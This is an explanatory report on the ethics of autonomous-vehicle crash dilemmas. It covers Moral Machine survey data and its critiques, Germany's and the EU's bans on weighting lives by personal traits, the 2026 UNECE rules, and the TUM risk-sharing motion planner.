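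From these choices, Habla and colleagues estimated how many passengers' lives the average respondent weighed equally with one pedestrian's. The average respondent would let three passengers die, but not four, to spare a lone adult pedestrian. The break-even number was about six passengers for a child and about two for a jaywalker. In the basic version, each further pedestrian counted for roughly one passenger. Respondents chose as if swerving into anyone carried a large fixed penalty, and otherwise counted lives equally. Habla and colleagues compare this to threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong until enough lives depend on it.

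The Swedes favoured pedestrians, whereas the Americans favoured the passenger when one life was at stake on each side. The two results may have a common cause, because in both scenarios more people preferred that the car stay on course.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to their website saw pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The dilemmas tested nine factors:

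- people or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly
- higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six factors: species, number, age, status, fitness and gender. The computer varied three other factors at random throughout, so a player choosing between old and young might also be choosing between passengers and jaywalkers.

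To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect of each. For age, this is the probability that players spare young characters minus the probability that they spare elderly ones, averaged over all the other factors. If players face 1,000 dilemmas between young and elderly people and spare the young in 745 and the elderly in 255, the effect is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. Each group's place in the car or on the crossing, and whether it is crossing legally, are assigned at random, so these features favor the young as often as the old and cancel out. An effect of 0 means that the factor made no difference, and an effect of 1 means that players always chose according to it.

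The actual effect for age was 0.49. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the other effects: 0.58 for sparing people over pets, 0.51 for sparing more lives, and 0.35 each for sparing people of higher status and those who crossed legally. The remaining four were below 0.2. An effect of 0.35 means that the higher-status side survived about two times in three.

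Using these numbers as weights in the decision rule would be a mistake. The nearly equal effects of age and number don't show how many elderly people players would let die for one child. The average also doesn't show how opinion is distributed. An effect of 0.49 could arise if about three quarters of players always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or if 49% always saved the young and the other 51%, a majority, gave age no weight.

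The preferences varied more between countries than between kinds of people within them. Almost half a million players gave their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any preference. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their players' answers: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some places with French ties). Preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Players from countries with individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group.

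*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores for four countries on a scale from 0, the weakest national preference, to 1, the strongest. For sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Japan scores 0 for sparing more lives, which makes its preference the weakest of the 117 countries ranked but does not mean that Japanese players were indifferent to how many lives were saved.

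The 40 million decisions came from players who chose to visit the site, so the sample is not representative. Awad and colleagues think it resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to adopt driverless cars early. Players also knew exactly who everyone was and who would die, which no real car could know.

### Offering equal treatment

Players who thought age should not count had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this forced choice produced much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally.

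When people had to choose between the two groups, 96.1% would save children over elderly people. When they could also choose to treat both groups equally, 77.3% did so and only 22.2% chose the children. The change was even larger for gender: 87.7% saved women when forced to choose, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could. The preference for saving more lives fell less, from 99.6% to 60%.

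Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the game had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wants cars to use race to decide whom to save.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected to Bigman and Gray's wording. They argued that the third option sounded kinder than it was because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. It could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this problem and run a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for treating young and old equally fell to 61.1%, still a majority, while 81.6% now wanted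 to save more lives.

The reply also contained unpublished data from the game. After their 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The settings of 585,531 players clearly favoured saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers. For fitness, gender, swerving and protecting passengers, the most common setting was the midpoint. The two methods clearly disagreed only on status. Players had favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas, but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

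The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may not have wanted to contradict themselves by moving it. Many players did move the age slider towards the middle, but the preference for the young remained strong.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair also point out that "equally" is ambiguous. It might mean ignoring who the people are and following some other rule, such as staying on course, or drawing lots. Bigman and Gray meant the first, whereas *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) offers participants a "treat equally" option and describes it as randomisation. With three people on one side and one on the other, a coin toss would kill the larger group half the time, even though hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted to save the smaller group.

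### What survives both methods

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, spelled out what an impartial car would do. Their 102 participants could choose to save one person or the other, or pick one of three impartial rules: stay on course, choose at random or alternate. Staying on course was the most popular of the three, and alternating the least. Participants picked one of these rules 89.5% of the time when the choice was between a man and a woman, and 73.5% of the time when it was between a doctor and a homeless person. When it was between a child and an elderly person, they did so only 41% of the time, and mostly saved the child.

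The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. The 2020 figures come from Bigman and Gray's second study, which had the more neutral wording.

| Factor | Effect in the Moral Machine | Would ignore it, 2020 | Chose an impartial rule, 2025 | Most common slider setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 0.51 | 17.9% | not asked | Favour the larger group |
| Age | 0.49 | 61.1% | 41% | Favour the young |
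| Crossing legally | 0.35 | under half | not asked | Favour the lawful |
| Social status | 0.35 | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 88.8% | not asked | Equal |
| Gender | 0.12 | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |

Saving more lives is the only one of these preferences that clearly appears under every method used to test it. People also preferred saving humans over pets when they answered with sliders, but Bigman and Gray did not ask about it. A bare majority (53.1%) favoured lawful pedestrians in the 2020 study. Preferences based on status, fitness and gender lose their support once people can choose to ignore those traits.

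Most of Bigman and Gray's participants would ignore age, but the sliders and the 2025 study suggest the opposite. A sample of 102 is too small to resolve this disagreement. All of these questions also compare children with elderly people, so they provide little evidence about whether people think a 30-year-old should take priority over a 50-year-old.

People's answers also depend on how the dilemma is presented. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, showed people traffic dilemmas either as simple drawings or as 3D animations. Those who saw animations gave more weight to physical harm and vulnerability and less to preserving the car. The Moral Machine used still pictures, and its results might have been somewhat different with animations.

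### What a majority can justify

The philosopher John Harris rejects using people's preferences to decide what the car should do. In a passage that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote, he compares it to "deciding whether the world is flat by finding out what people would prefer". He also complains that the players' answers were uninformed and instant, as in a computer game. Some later experiments have encouraged quick answers. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), for example, reused the original pictures and told participants to answer on gut instinct.

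Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not follow the public on age, and they never proposed to settle the ethics by vote. German ethics guidelines already reject distinctions by age. But Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that no group is obviously better to consult than the public, because the order and wording of cases sway professional philosophers' intuitions too. Democracies also routinely turn majority preferences into law, within the limits of constitutional rights.

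A majority has a good claim to choose between defensible rules. For example, when one life is at stake on either side, a car that stays on course and a car that draws lots both ignore who the people are. If most people prefer the first, that is a sufficient reason to build it, since nobody could complain that the choice treats them as worth less than anyone else. Public opinion also helps predict whether people will ride in the cars, and a rule saves no one if they refuse. But the prospect of public anger is not a reason for the person the car kills to accept the rule.

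It is often unclear what the majority wants. The 2016 participants thought the sacrifice was moral, but they did not want to buy a car that would make it or have the law require it, so a government could cite their answers to support opposite policies. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, found that people preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers rather than AI. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, note that people do not always judge humans and machines by the same standard, which makes it uncertain which standard a car should follow.

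Anyone basing a worldwide rule for cars on public opinion would also have to decide how much weight to give each person's answers. The national samples that Awad and colleagues compared ranged from 101 people to 448,125. If every player counts equally, a few large countries dominate the result. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead treats each of 137 countries as one voter, so a hundred people in one country can count for as much as several hundred thousand in another.

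The preference for sparing high-status people shows most clearly why majority support is not enough to justify a rule. It was stronger in countries with more economic inequality, so cars that followed local opinion would tend to protect poor people least where they are already furthest behind. Homeless people are probably rare among players of an online game, and even if all of them took part, they would be too few in any country to outvote such a rule. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair accept that there must be some way to dismiss a majority's preference when the majority targets a minority for dubious reasons.

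They raise the same worry about age, imagining a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly. Surveys find the opposite preference, for saving the young. Adults who want the car to spare children are going against their own interests to protect people who cannot vote. A rule that favours the young can also be seen as a trade within each person's life, giving more protection in youth and less in old age, whereas a rule that favours executives over homeless people mostly benefits one group at another's expense. This removes one reason to distrust people who say age should count, though it does not prove that they are right.

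One way to limit the damage is to let experts decide which considerations are admissible and let the public decide how much each one matters. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach of this sort, which combines lay intuitions with expert judgement. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025) calculates weights for a car from the choices of 89 people. Physical and psychological harm received the most weight. The six attributes included fair innings (the idea that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life) but not social status, so participants could not give status any weight.

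A machine that learned its weights from people's choices, as Russell proposes, would have no such filter unless its designers added one. It would learn a preference for high-status people from the Moral Machine data, although the same players mostly rejected that preference when they could state a policy. Researchers now also give these dilemmas to language models, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each model by how closely its nine effects match the human ones. A model would need to favour higher-status people as strongly as the players did to get a perfect score.

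## Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has forbidden driverless cars to weight lives by personal characteristics, so manufacturers may not program them to favour the young or the high-status, whatever most people would prefer. The Act has no rule on whether a car may kill one person to save three. An expert commission had earlier failed to agree on that point, partly because of a court judgment about hijacked aircraft.

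### The hijacked-aircraft judgment

Germany's Aviation Security Act once allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. If the plane were heading for a crowded stadium, shooting it down would kill the innocent passengers but save many more people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006.

The court relied on the right to life and on Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution: "Human dignity shall be inviolable." The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which later advised the government on driverless cars, summarises the court's reasoning that a state degrades innocent people to mere instruments, and no longer treats them as subjects, when it sacrifices them to save other potential victims. The court also held that the passengers' lives had full protection even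 if they had only minutes left. This counts against weighing life-years, because if a few minutes of life deserve the same protection as decades, a 75-year-old's 12 remaining years cannot make her life count for less than a 30-year-old's.

"Instrument" has a broad meaning here. If the passengers vanished just before the missile hit, shooting down the plane would still save the stadium, so the air force does not need their deaths in the way that Thomson's surgeon needs his visitor's organs. The objection is that the state gives up some people's lives for the benefit of others. A passenger in a car that swerves to save pedestrians could make the same complaint, even though her body plays no part in saving them.

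Absolute bans like this are rare in law, which usually balances competing interests. The Ethics Commission compares this one to the ban on torturing people in custody. It says lawmakers should follow the court's position, even though both constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute it.

### The Ethics Commission's rules

The transport minister appointed the commission in 2016. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Constitutional Court, and the other 13 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 they published 20 rules, three of which deal directly with unavoidable crashes.

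Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The members knew that the rule could go wrong, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. They adopted it anyway because it would work in most cases and engineers could implement it.

Under Rule 8, engineers cannot program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. The rule depends on German criminal law's distinction between unlawful and culpable acts. In 1951 the lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway freight car heading for a crowded passenger train. A railway official switches it onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he knew it would. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. But excusing him afterward does not make his act lawful, and the Ethics Commission warns against turning such verdicts into programming.

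Rule 9 has four parts:

- A car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who do not.

The commission defends its position on offsetting at some length but gives no separate reason for listing age alongside gender. The court's view that a short remaining life deserves full protection would supply one. That reason would not persuade someone who accepts that the old and the young have equal dignity but thinks that fairness over a lifetime favours the young.

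### Where the commission disagreed

It is not obvious how a car can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another. In its explanation, the Ethics Commission first argues that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could respect human dignity, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest when the decision is made. This is the ex ante argument, with the added condition that the programming reduce every road user's risk equally.

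That condition is hard to meet, because saving the greater number leaves the most frequent passengers worse off. Read strictly, the argument supports better brakes and lower speeds, which make almost everyone safer, but it does not support swerving into the wall.

The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It calls the individual "sacrosanct" and says nobody has a duty to die for others, even when this is the only way to save them. On this view, it is always wrong for an automated vehicle to kill someone, but the manufacturer is not necessarily liable. The commission compares the case to a death caused by a faulty airbag, where the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent the death.

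In the next paragraph the commission allows a possible exception. If several people are already in imminent danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible, it seems reasonable to choose the action that leads to the fewest deaths. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study. Kirchmair concludes that they had no consistent explanation for Rule 9. He also quotes Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm. Hilgendorf suspects that people can maintain that one life weighs as much as many only while such decisions "remain textbook fictions".

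Much depends on who counts as already in danger. Suppose a car is sliding towards three people and can steer so that it hits only one of them. All three would otherwise die, so steering puts nobody in new danger, and it is hard to see who could object. The passenger's case is different because she will survive if the car stays on the road. Only the swerve threatens her life, even if anyone in a car without brakes could be said to be in danger.

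The commission was also uneasy about letting a programmer decide that the person in the car should die. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who sees children playing ahead and must either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. A human driver makes that choice himself, but in a highly automated car somebody else has made it for him, perhaps on the state's instructions. The commission thought this threatened his moral self-determination, even if the programmer chose correctly. It concluded that other people's safety does not automatically take priority over that of the car's user. Yet the last part of Rule 9 forbids sacrificing people who took no part in creating the danger, and the children may well be such people.

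### The 2021 Act and the 2022 decree

The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), turned part of this into law, and parliament passed it almost unchanged. It covers vehicles that drive themselves without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e(2) requires each of them to have an accident-avoidance system that

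- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) gives human life the highest priority when the car must damage one kind of legal interest or another, such as life or property; and
- (c) does not apply any further weighting by personal characteristics when the car must endanger one human life or another.

The German government bases these rules on human dignity and on the right to life and physical integrity. Its explanation lists age, sex, and physical or mental constitution only as examples of personal characteristics, so the ban presumably covers occupation and social status too. Germany's 2022 law on hospital triage also rejected age as a criterion. The government decided not to regulate particular dilemmas, since any list of them would be incomplete.

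The manufacturer must declare that its vehicle meets these requirements before the Federal Motor Transport Authority will grant an operating permit. The bill also requires each vehicle to have a human technical supervisor, who can switch it off or propose a manoeuvre. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, so a supervisor could not simply order it to hit one person instead of another.

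Parliament neither adopted the ban on offsetting nor required cars to save the larger number. Paragraph (c) does not settle whether a car may consider the number of people at risk, because the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it.

The wording of (c) is also narrower than that of Rule 9, which prohibits any *distinction* by personal features. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the impact would kill a 30-year-old with a probability of 0.2 and a frail 75-year-old with a probability of 0.5. If both lives have equal weight, the car hits the younger person, because this causes fewer expected deaths. Age has changed the probability of death, *p*, in the decision rule, but not the weight, *w*. Rule 9 seems to forbid this use of age, but the Act arguably allows it, since neither life is given more weight. In this case, a ban on counting life-years protects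 older people, but a ban on any use of age would harm them.

A decree of June 2022 added a rule for cars that can protect their occupants' lives only by endangering other people's. Such a car must not rank the other people's safety below that of its occupants, but the decree does not require it to rank their safety higher. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to the Mercedes representative who had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

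### One passenger and three pedestrians under German law

Suppose again that a car must kill either its 30-year-old passenger or three pedestrians aged 75. The table shows how the Act's ban and the decree apply to six possible programs.

| Program | Who dies | Section 1e(2)(c) of the Act | 2022 decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most life-years | Pedestrians | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Always protect occupants | Pedestrians | Allows it | Forbids it |
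| Always protect people outside | Passenger | Allows it | Allows it |
| Save the greater number | Passenger | Allows it | Allows it |
| Always stay on course | Pedestrians | Allows it | Allows it |
| Toss a coin | Either | Allows it | Allows it |

A car that maximises welfare by counting life-years in effect gives the passenger a weight of about 4. Under the Act her weight has to be 1, so the same car now spares the pedestrians. But four of the six programs satisfy both rules, and they differ on who should die.

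Paragraph (a) does not clearly settle this, even though one death is less harm than three. Most German legal scholars read Article 1(1) of the Basic Law as strictly forbidding the state to offset lives, and a statute cannot override the constitution. If a car swerved, its manufacturer could appeal to paragraph (a) and the passenger's family to human dignity. Kirchmair objects that the legislature has in practice left the decision to private companies.

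Rule 9 is stricter than the decree in one respect. Suppose a car must either stay on the road and kill one pedestrian or leave it and kill its three passengers. A program that saves the greater number would kill the pedestrian. This arguably satisfies the decree, because he is sacrificed for being outnumbered rather than for being outside the car. But Rule 9 forbids sacrificing him if he had no part in creating the risk, a protection that Parliament did not write into the Act.

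Kirchmair wrote in 2023 that software might soon count the people in a car's path, but that reliably telling their age or occupation, or predicting who would survive a collision, was much further off. Lawmakers had therefore banned distinctions that cars could barely make at the time, but left open how cars should use the number of people at risk, which they could plausibly obtain. Image recognition has improved since then, so the ban is likely to matter more.

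### Whether European human rights law allows counting

Kirchmair argues that other European countries could require cars to save the greater number. He relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The article forbids states from killing people intentionally, with narrow exceptions, and obliges them to take reasonable measures against known dangers, including dangerous traffic.

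In his view, the state interferes with the right to life whether it requires cars to count people or forbids them to. Both options therefore need a justification, and neither can be ruled out just because it leads to someone's death.

The Convention also has no explicit guarantee of dignity like Germany's. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state may sometimes expose innocent people to lethal force. In the Finogenov case, Russian forces had pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where terrorists were holding hostages. The court found that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. Kirchmair admits that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. This makes the case a weak precedent for the swerve, which puts the passenger's life at risk without any benefit to her.

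His better argument is that a crash differs from a hijacking. Shooting down a plane means deliberately killing people who are almost certain to die, whereas a car usually compares probabilities of harm. Road users also face broadly similar dangers, unlike the separate groups in the plane and the stadium. Road users can therefore see themselves as a community that shares a risk and agrees in advance to reduce it.

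A defender of the dignity view can answer that the number of deaths becomes predictable over many crashes. Suppose that swerving kills the passenger half the time, while staying on course kills each of three pedestrians 90% of the time. In 1,000 such crashes, always swerving will kill about 500 passengers to prevent about 2,700 deaths. The state knows roughly how many passengers will die, even though it doesn't know which ones. But any state that permits road traffic knows that people will die, and hardly anyone thinks this violates their dignity. Kirchmair's distinction is most convincing when the swerve leaves the passenger a real chance of survival. He thinks the duty to protect life might well favour the larger group even when the passenger is almost certain to die, but that situation is much closer to the aircraft case.

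Defenders of the dignity view can also argue that the state's duty not to kill innocent people is absolute, while its duty to protect people extends only to permissible means. This would explain why the air force must let the plane reach the stadium. The argument works less well for a car with failed brakes, because the car is itself the threat, whereas the air force is only a possible rescuer. Someone could therefore accept the court's decision about the plane and still think the law may require the car to swerve. The judgment applies more directly to the parked car that could block the runaway bus, since that car is also only a possible rescuer.

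Kirchmair's remaining arguments are weaker. He points out that the law treats genocide as worse than murder, and that the law of war compares the number of civilian deaths with the military advantage of an attack. These examples show that more deaths are worse than fewer, which is consistent with the dignity view that the state may not kill one innocent person to prevent the others from dying.

He concludes that Article 2 probably neither forbids nor requires a rule that saves the greater number, and that only a ruling by the European court would settle the question. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger argues instead that programming a car to kill the smallest number of people would be inadmissible under Article 2 and would violate human dignity, although other Austrian scholars disagree with her.

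### Rules outside Germany

The ban on weighing personal characteristics now applies throughout the European Union. The European Commission's (2022) rules for approving fully automated vehicles closely follow the German ones. As quoted by Kirchmair, they forbid "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a car cannot avoid choosing between risks to human life, and they forbid ranking its occupants above people outside. The EU rules require cars to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, but they do not specify whether a car may hit a smaller group to save a larger one. They also require cars to take the vulnerability of road users into account. This fits with the ban if it means leaving more room for pedestrians than for other cars, but if it means estimating how frail a particular pedestrian is, it raises the same difficulty as the example of the 30-year-old and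 the 75-year-old.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left this ban in place when it updated the rules in March. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The update lifted that limit for cars that park themselves, which may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone in their path. At such low speeds, engineers can prevent most dilemmas by making the car stop.

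The vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets rules with a wider reach, as it also includes countries such as China, Japan and the United States. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation has two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Both texts rely mainly on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

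*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the January draft of the text that the United States helped to write. Under this draft, the system must not cause a collision, and when it cannot avoid one it must "aim to mitigate its severity". The draft sets no numerical standard for this. Between April and June, negotiators revised the companion text for countries that approve vehicles before sale, but UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists no change to the rules on collisions.

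Whether the requirement to mitigate severity favors the passenger or the pedestrians depends on how severity is defined. If it means the number of deaths, the car should swerve. If it means the worst injury to any one person, the options are equally severe, since each kills someone. If engineers measured it by the force of the impact on the car, hitting the concrete wall would be more severe, so the car would hit the pedestrians. The phrase itself also leaves room for counting life-years, since someone could call the loss of 50 years more severe than the loss of 36, but Germany and the EU exclude that reading with their explicit ban.

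The negotiators have also discussed whether animals should count as road users. After a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures, they agreed in May to explore the idea further, though some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Germany's Rule 7 would still put human safety first.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month. But a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July still describes one of the two texts, Regulation No. 185 for countries with pre-sale approval, as a draft. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The other text does not change any country's law automatically. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral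 dilemmas in the United States in 2023. The US government would have to adopt the text through its own procedures, and Sidley thinks it almost certainly will not.

Britain and China both supported the UN rules. China's delegate said that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries that adopt the version of the rules under the agreement to which the United States is a party may set stricter standards, so they could add a ban like Germany's. Regulators are now working on how to interpret the common rules. UNECE (2026) describes a guidance document, submitted to the forum in November, on how automated systems should perform in critical situations. Whatever the document recommends, engineers will need a way to measure the severity of a crash before a car can reduce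 it.

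## A motion planner that shares risk among road users

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have published one way to measure severity. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes open-source software that steers a self-driving car by estimating how likely each possible path is to injure each person nearby. The software is an early research design, but it shows in detail how a car could weigh people against one another using only probabilities.

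The planner generates many possible paths, works out every road user's risk on each, sets aside the paths that are too dangerous, and picks the one with the lowest cost. It then starts again at the next time step.

### Estimating each person's risk

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely position at each future moment, with a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability that the car and the road user will occupy the same space. This calculation accounts for uncertainty about where people will go, but not for the chance that the car's sensors have missed someone.

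Harm depends mainly on how suddenly the collision changes a person's velocity. If road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is

Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed at which they come together, and the fraction gives the lighter party most of the jolt. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 45 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 15 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2.

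A second formula, fitted to American crash records, turns this into a harm score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the crash data, and c_area depends on where the impact occurs. The constants for people inside vehicles differ from those for pedestrians and cyclists. The score is the probability of at least a serious injury, so the planner does not distinguish a death from a serious injury that the victim survives. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability.

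Geisslinger and colleagues also give the planner a maximum acceptable risk, whose value they leave to public debate. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Among acceptable paths, the planner weighs travel time and comfort as well as risk, so it may expose a cyclist to slightly more danger to get its passenger home sooner. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner considers only risk.

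### The cost function

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

- **Total risk:** the average of everyone's risk, which the planner tries to make as small as possible.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between any two people.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however improbable.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger.

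As Geisslinger and colleagues explain the discount, the whole sum amounts to

J = w_B × average of (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ + w_E × average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + w_M × (largest Hᵢ)^γ

Here Rᵢ is a person's risk, Hᵢ is the harm they would suffer in a collision, and rᵢ is their responsibility, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The three *w*s set how much each principle matters, and γ is an exponent of at least 1 that shrinks the harm term.

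The responsibility discount is the only part of the planner that explicitly gives people unequal weights. In the total, a pedestrian with a responsibility score of 0.3 counts 70% as much as someone with a score of zero. Breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle, or having had room to avoid the collision raises the score. The score depends on conduct and vehicles rather than age or status, but a car will often misjudge these facts. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one fleeing for his life.

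Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the design in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise their objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, saying that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose each other.

### Two ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a car has pulled out to overtake a cyclist when a truck appears in the opposite lane. The car can finish overtaking quickly or slowly. Going slowly makes a collision less severe but more likely, because the car spends longer in the truck's lane. The probabilities in this example are invented and much higher than real ones, and they leave out the truck driver, who is well protected.

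| | Fast pass | Slow pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 1% × 0.9 = 9 in 1,000 | 2% × 0.4 = 8 in 1,000 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.5% × 0.6 = 3 in 1,000 | 2% × 0.3 = 6 in 1,000 |
| Total risk | 12 in 1,000 | 14 in 1,000 |
| Difference between the two | 6 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Greatest harm | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Passing the cyclist slowly rather than quickly raises the passenger's risk by 3 in 1,000 and lowers the cyclist's by 1 in 1,000, so a car that minimises total risk passes quickly. The cyclist faces the higher risk at either speed, so a car that protects the worst-off person passes slowly. A car that only minimised a weighted total would pass slowly if it gave the cyclist's risk more than three times the weight of the passenger's.

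With equal weights, the planner passes slowly. The equality term alone outweighs the slow pass's higher average risk. This term can also favour raising one person's risk without making anyone safer. Suppose a third path leaves the cyclist's risk at 9 in 1,000, as in the fast pass, but raises the passenger's from 3 to 9. The average rises by 3 in 1,000 while the difference falls by 6, so a planner with equal weights ranks this path above the fast pass. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, the planner avoids the problem only if equality has less than half the weight of average risk.

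The term for the worst-off has a different weakness, because it depends on harm and ignores probability. If the slow pass also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.95, this term would favour the fast pass. It is also much larger than the other terms, so it has more influence even when the principles are given equal weights. On the fast pass, the greatest harm is 0.9 and the average risk is 0.006, and γ would have to be nearly 50 to make the two equal.

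### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. They gave the principles equal weights. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the tests left out responsibility.

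Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one kept the car's own risk about the same or raised it slightly, and clearly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because a collision does them more harm.

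The simulated injuries support this less clearly, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The results show that the software can shift estimated risk away from cyclists, but not how many injuries this would prevent.

TUM (2023) announced that its researchers would next test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. Geisslinger's (2024) dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the equal weights with ones derived from a survey of people's preferences.

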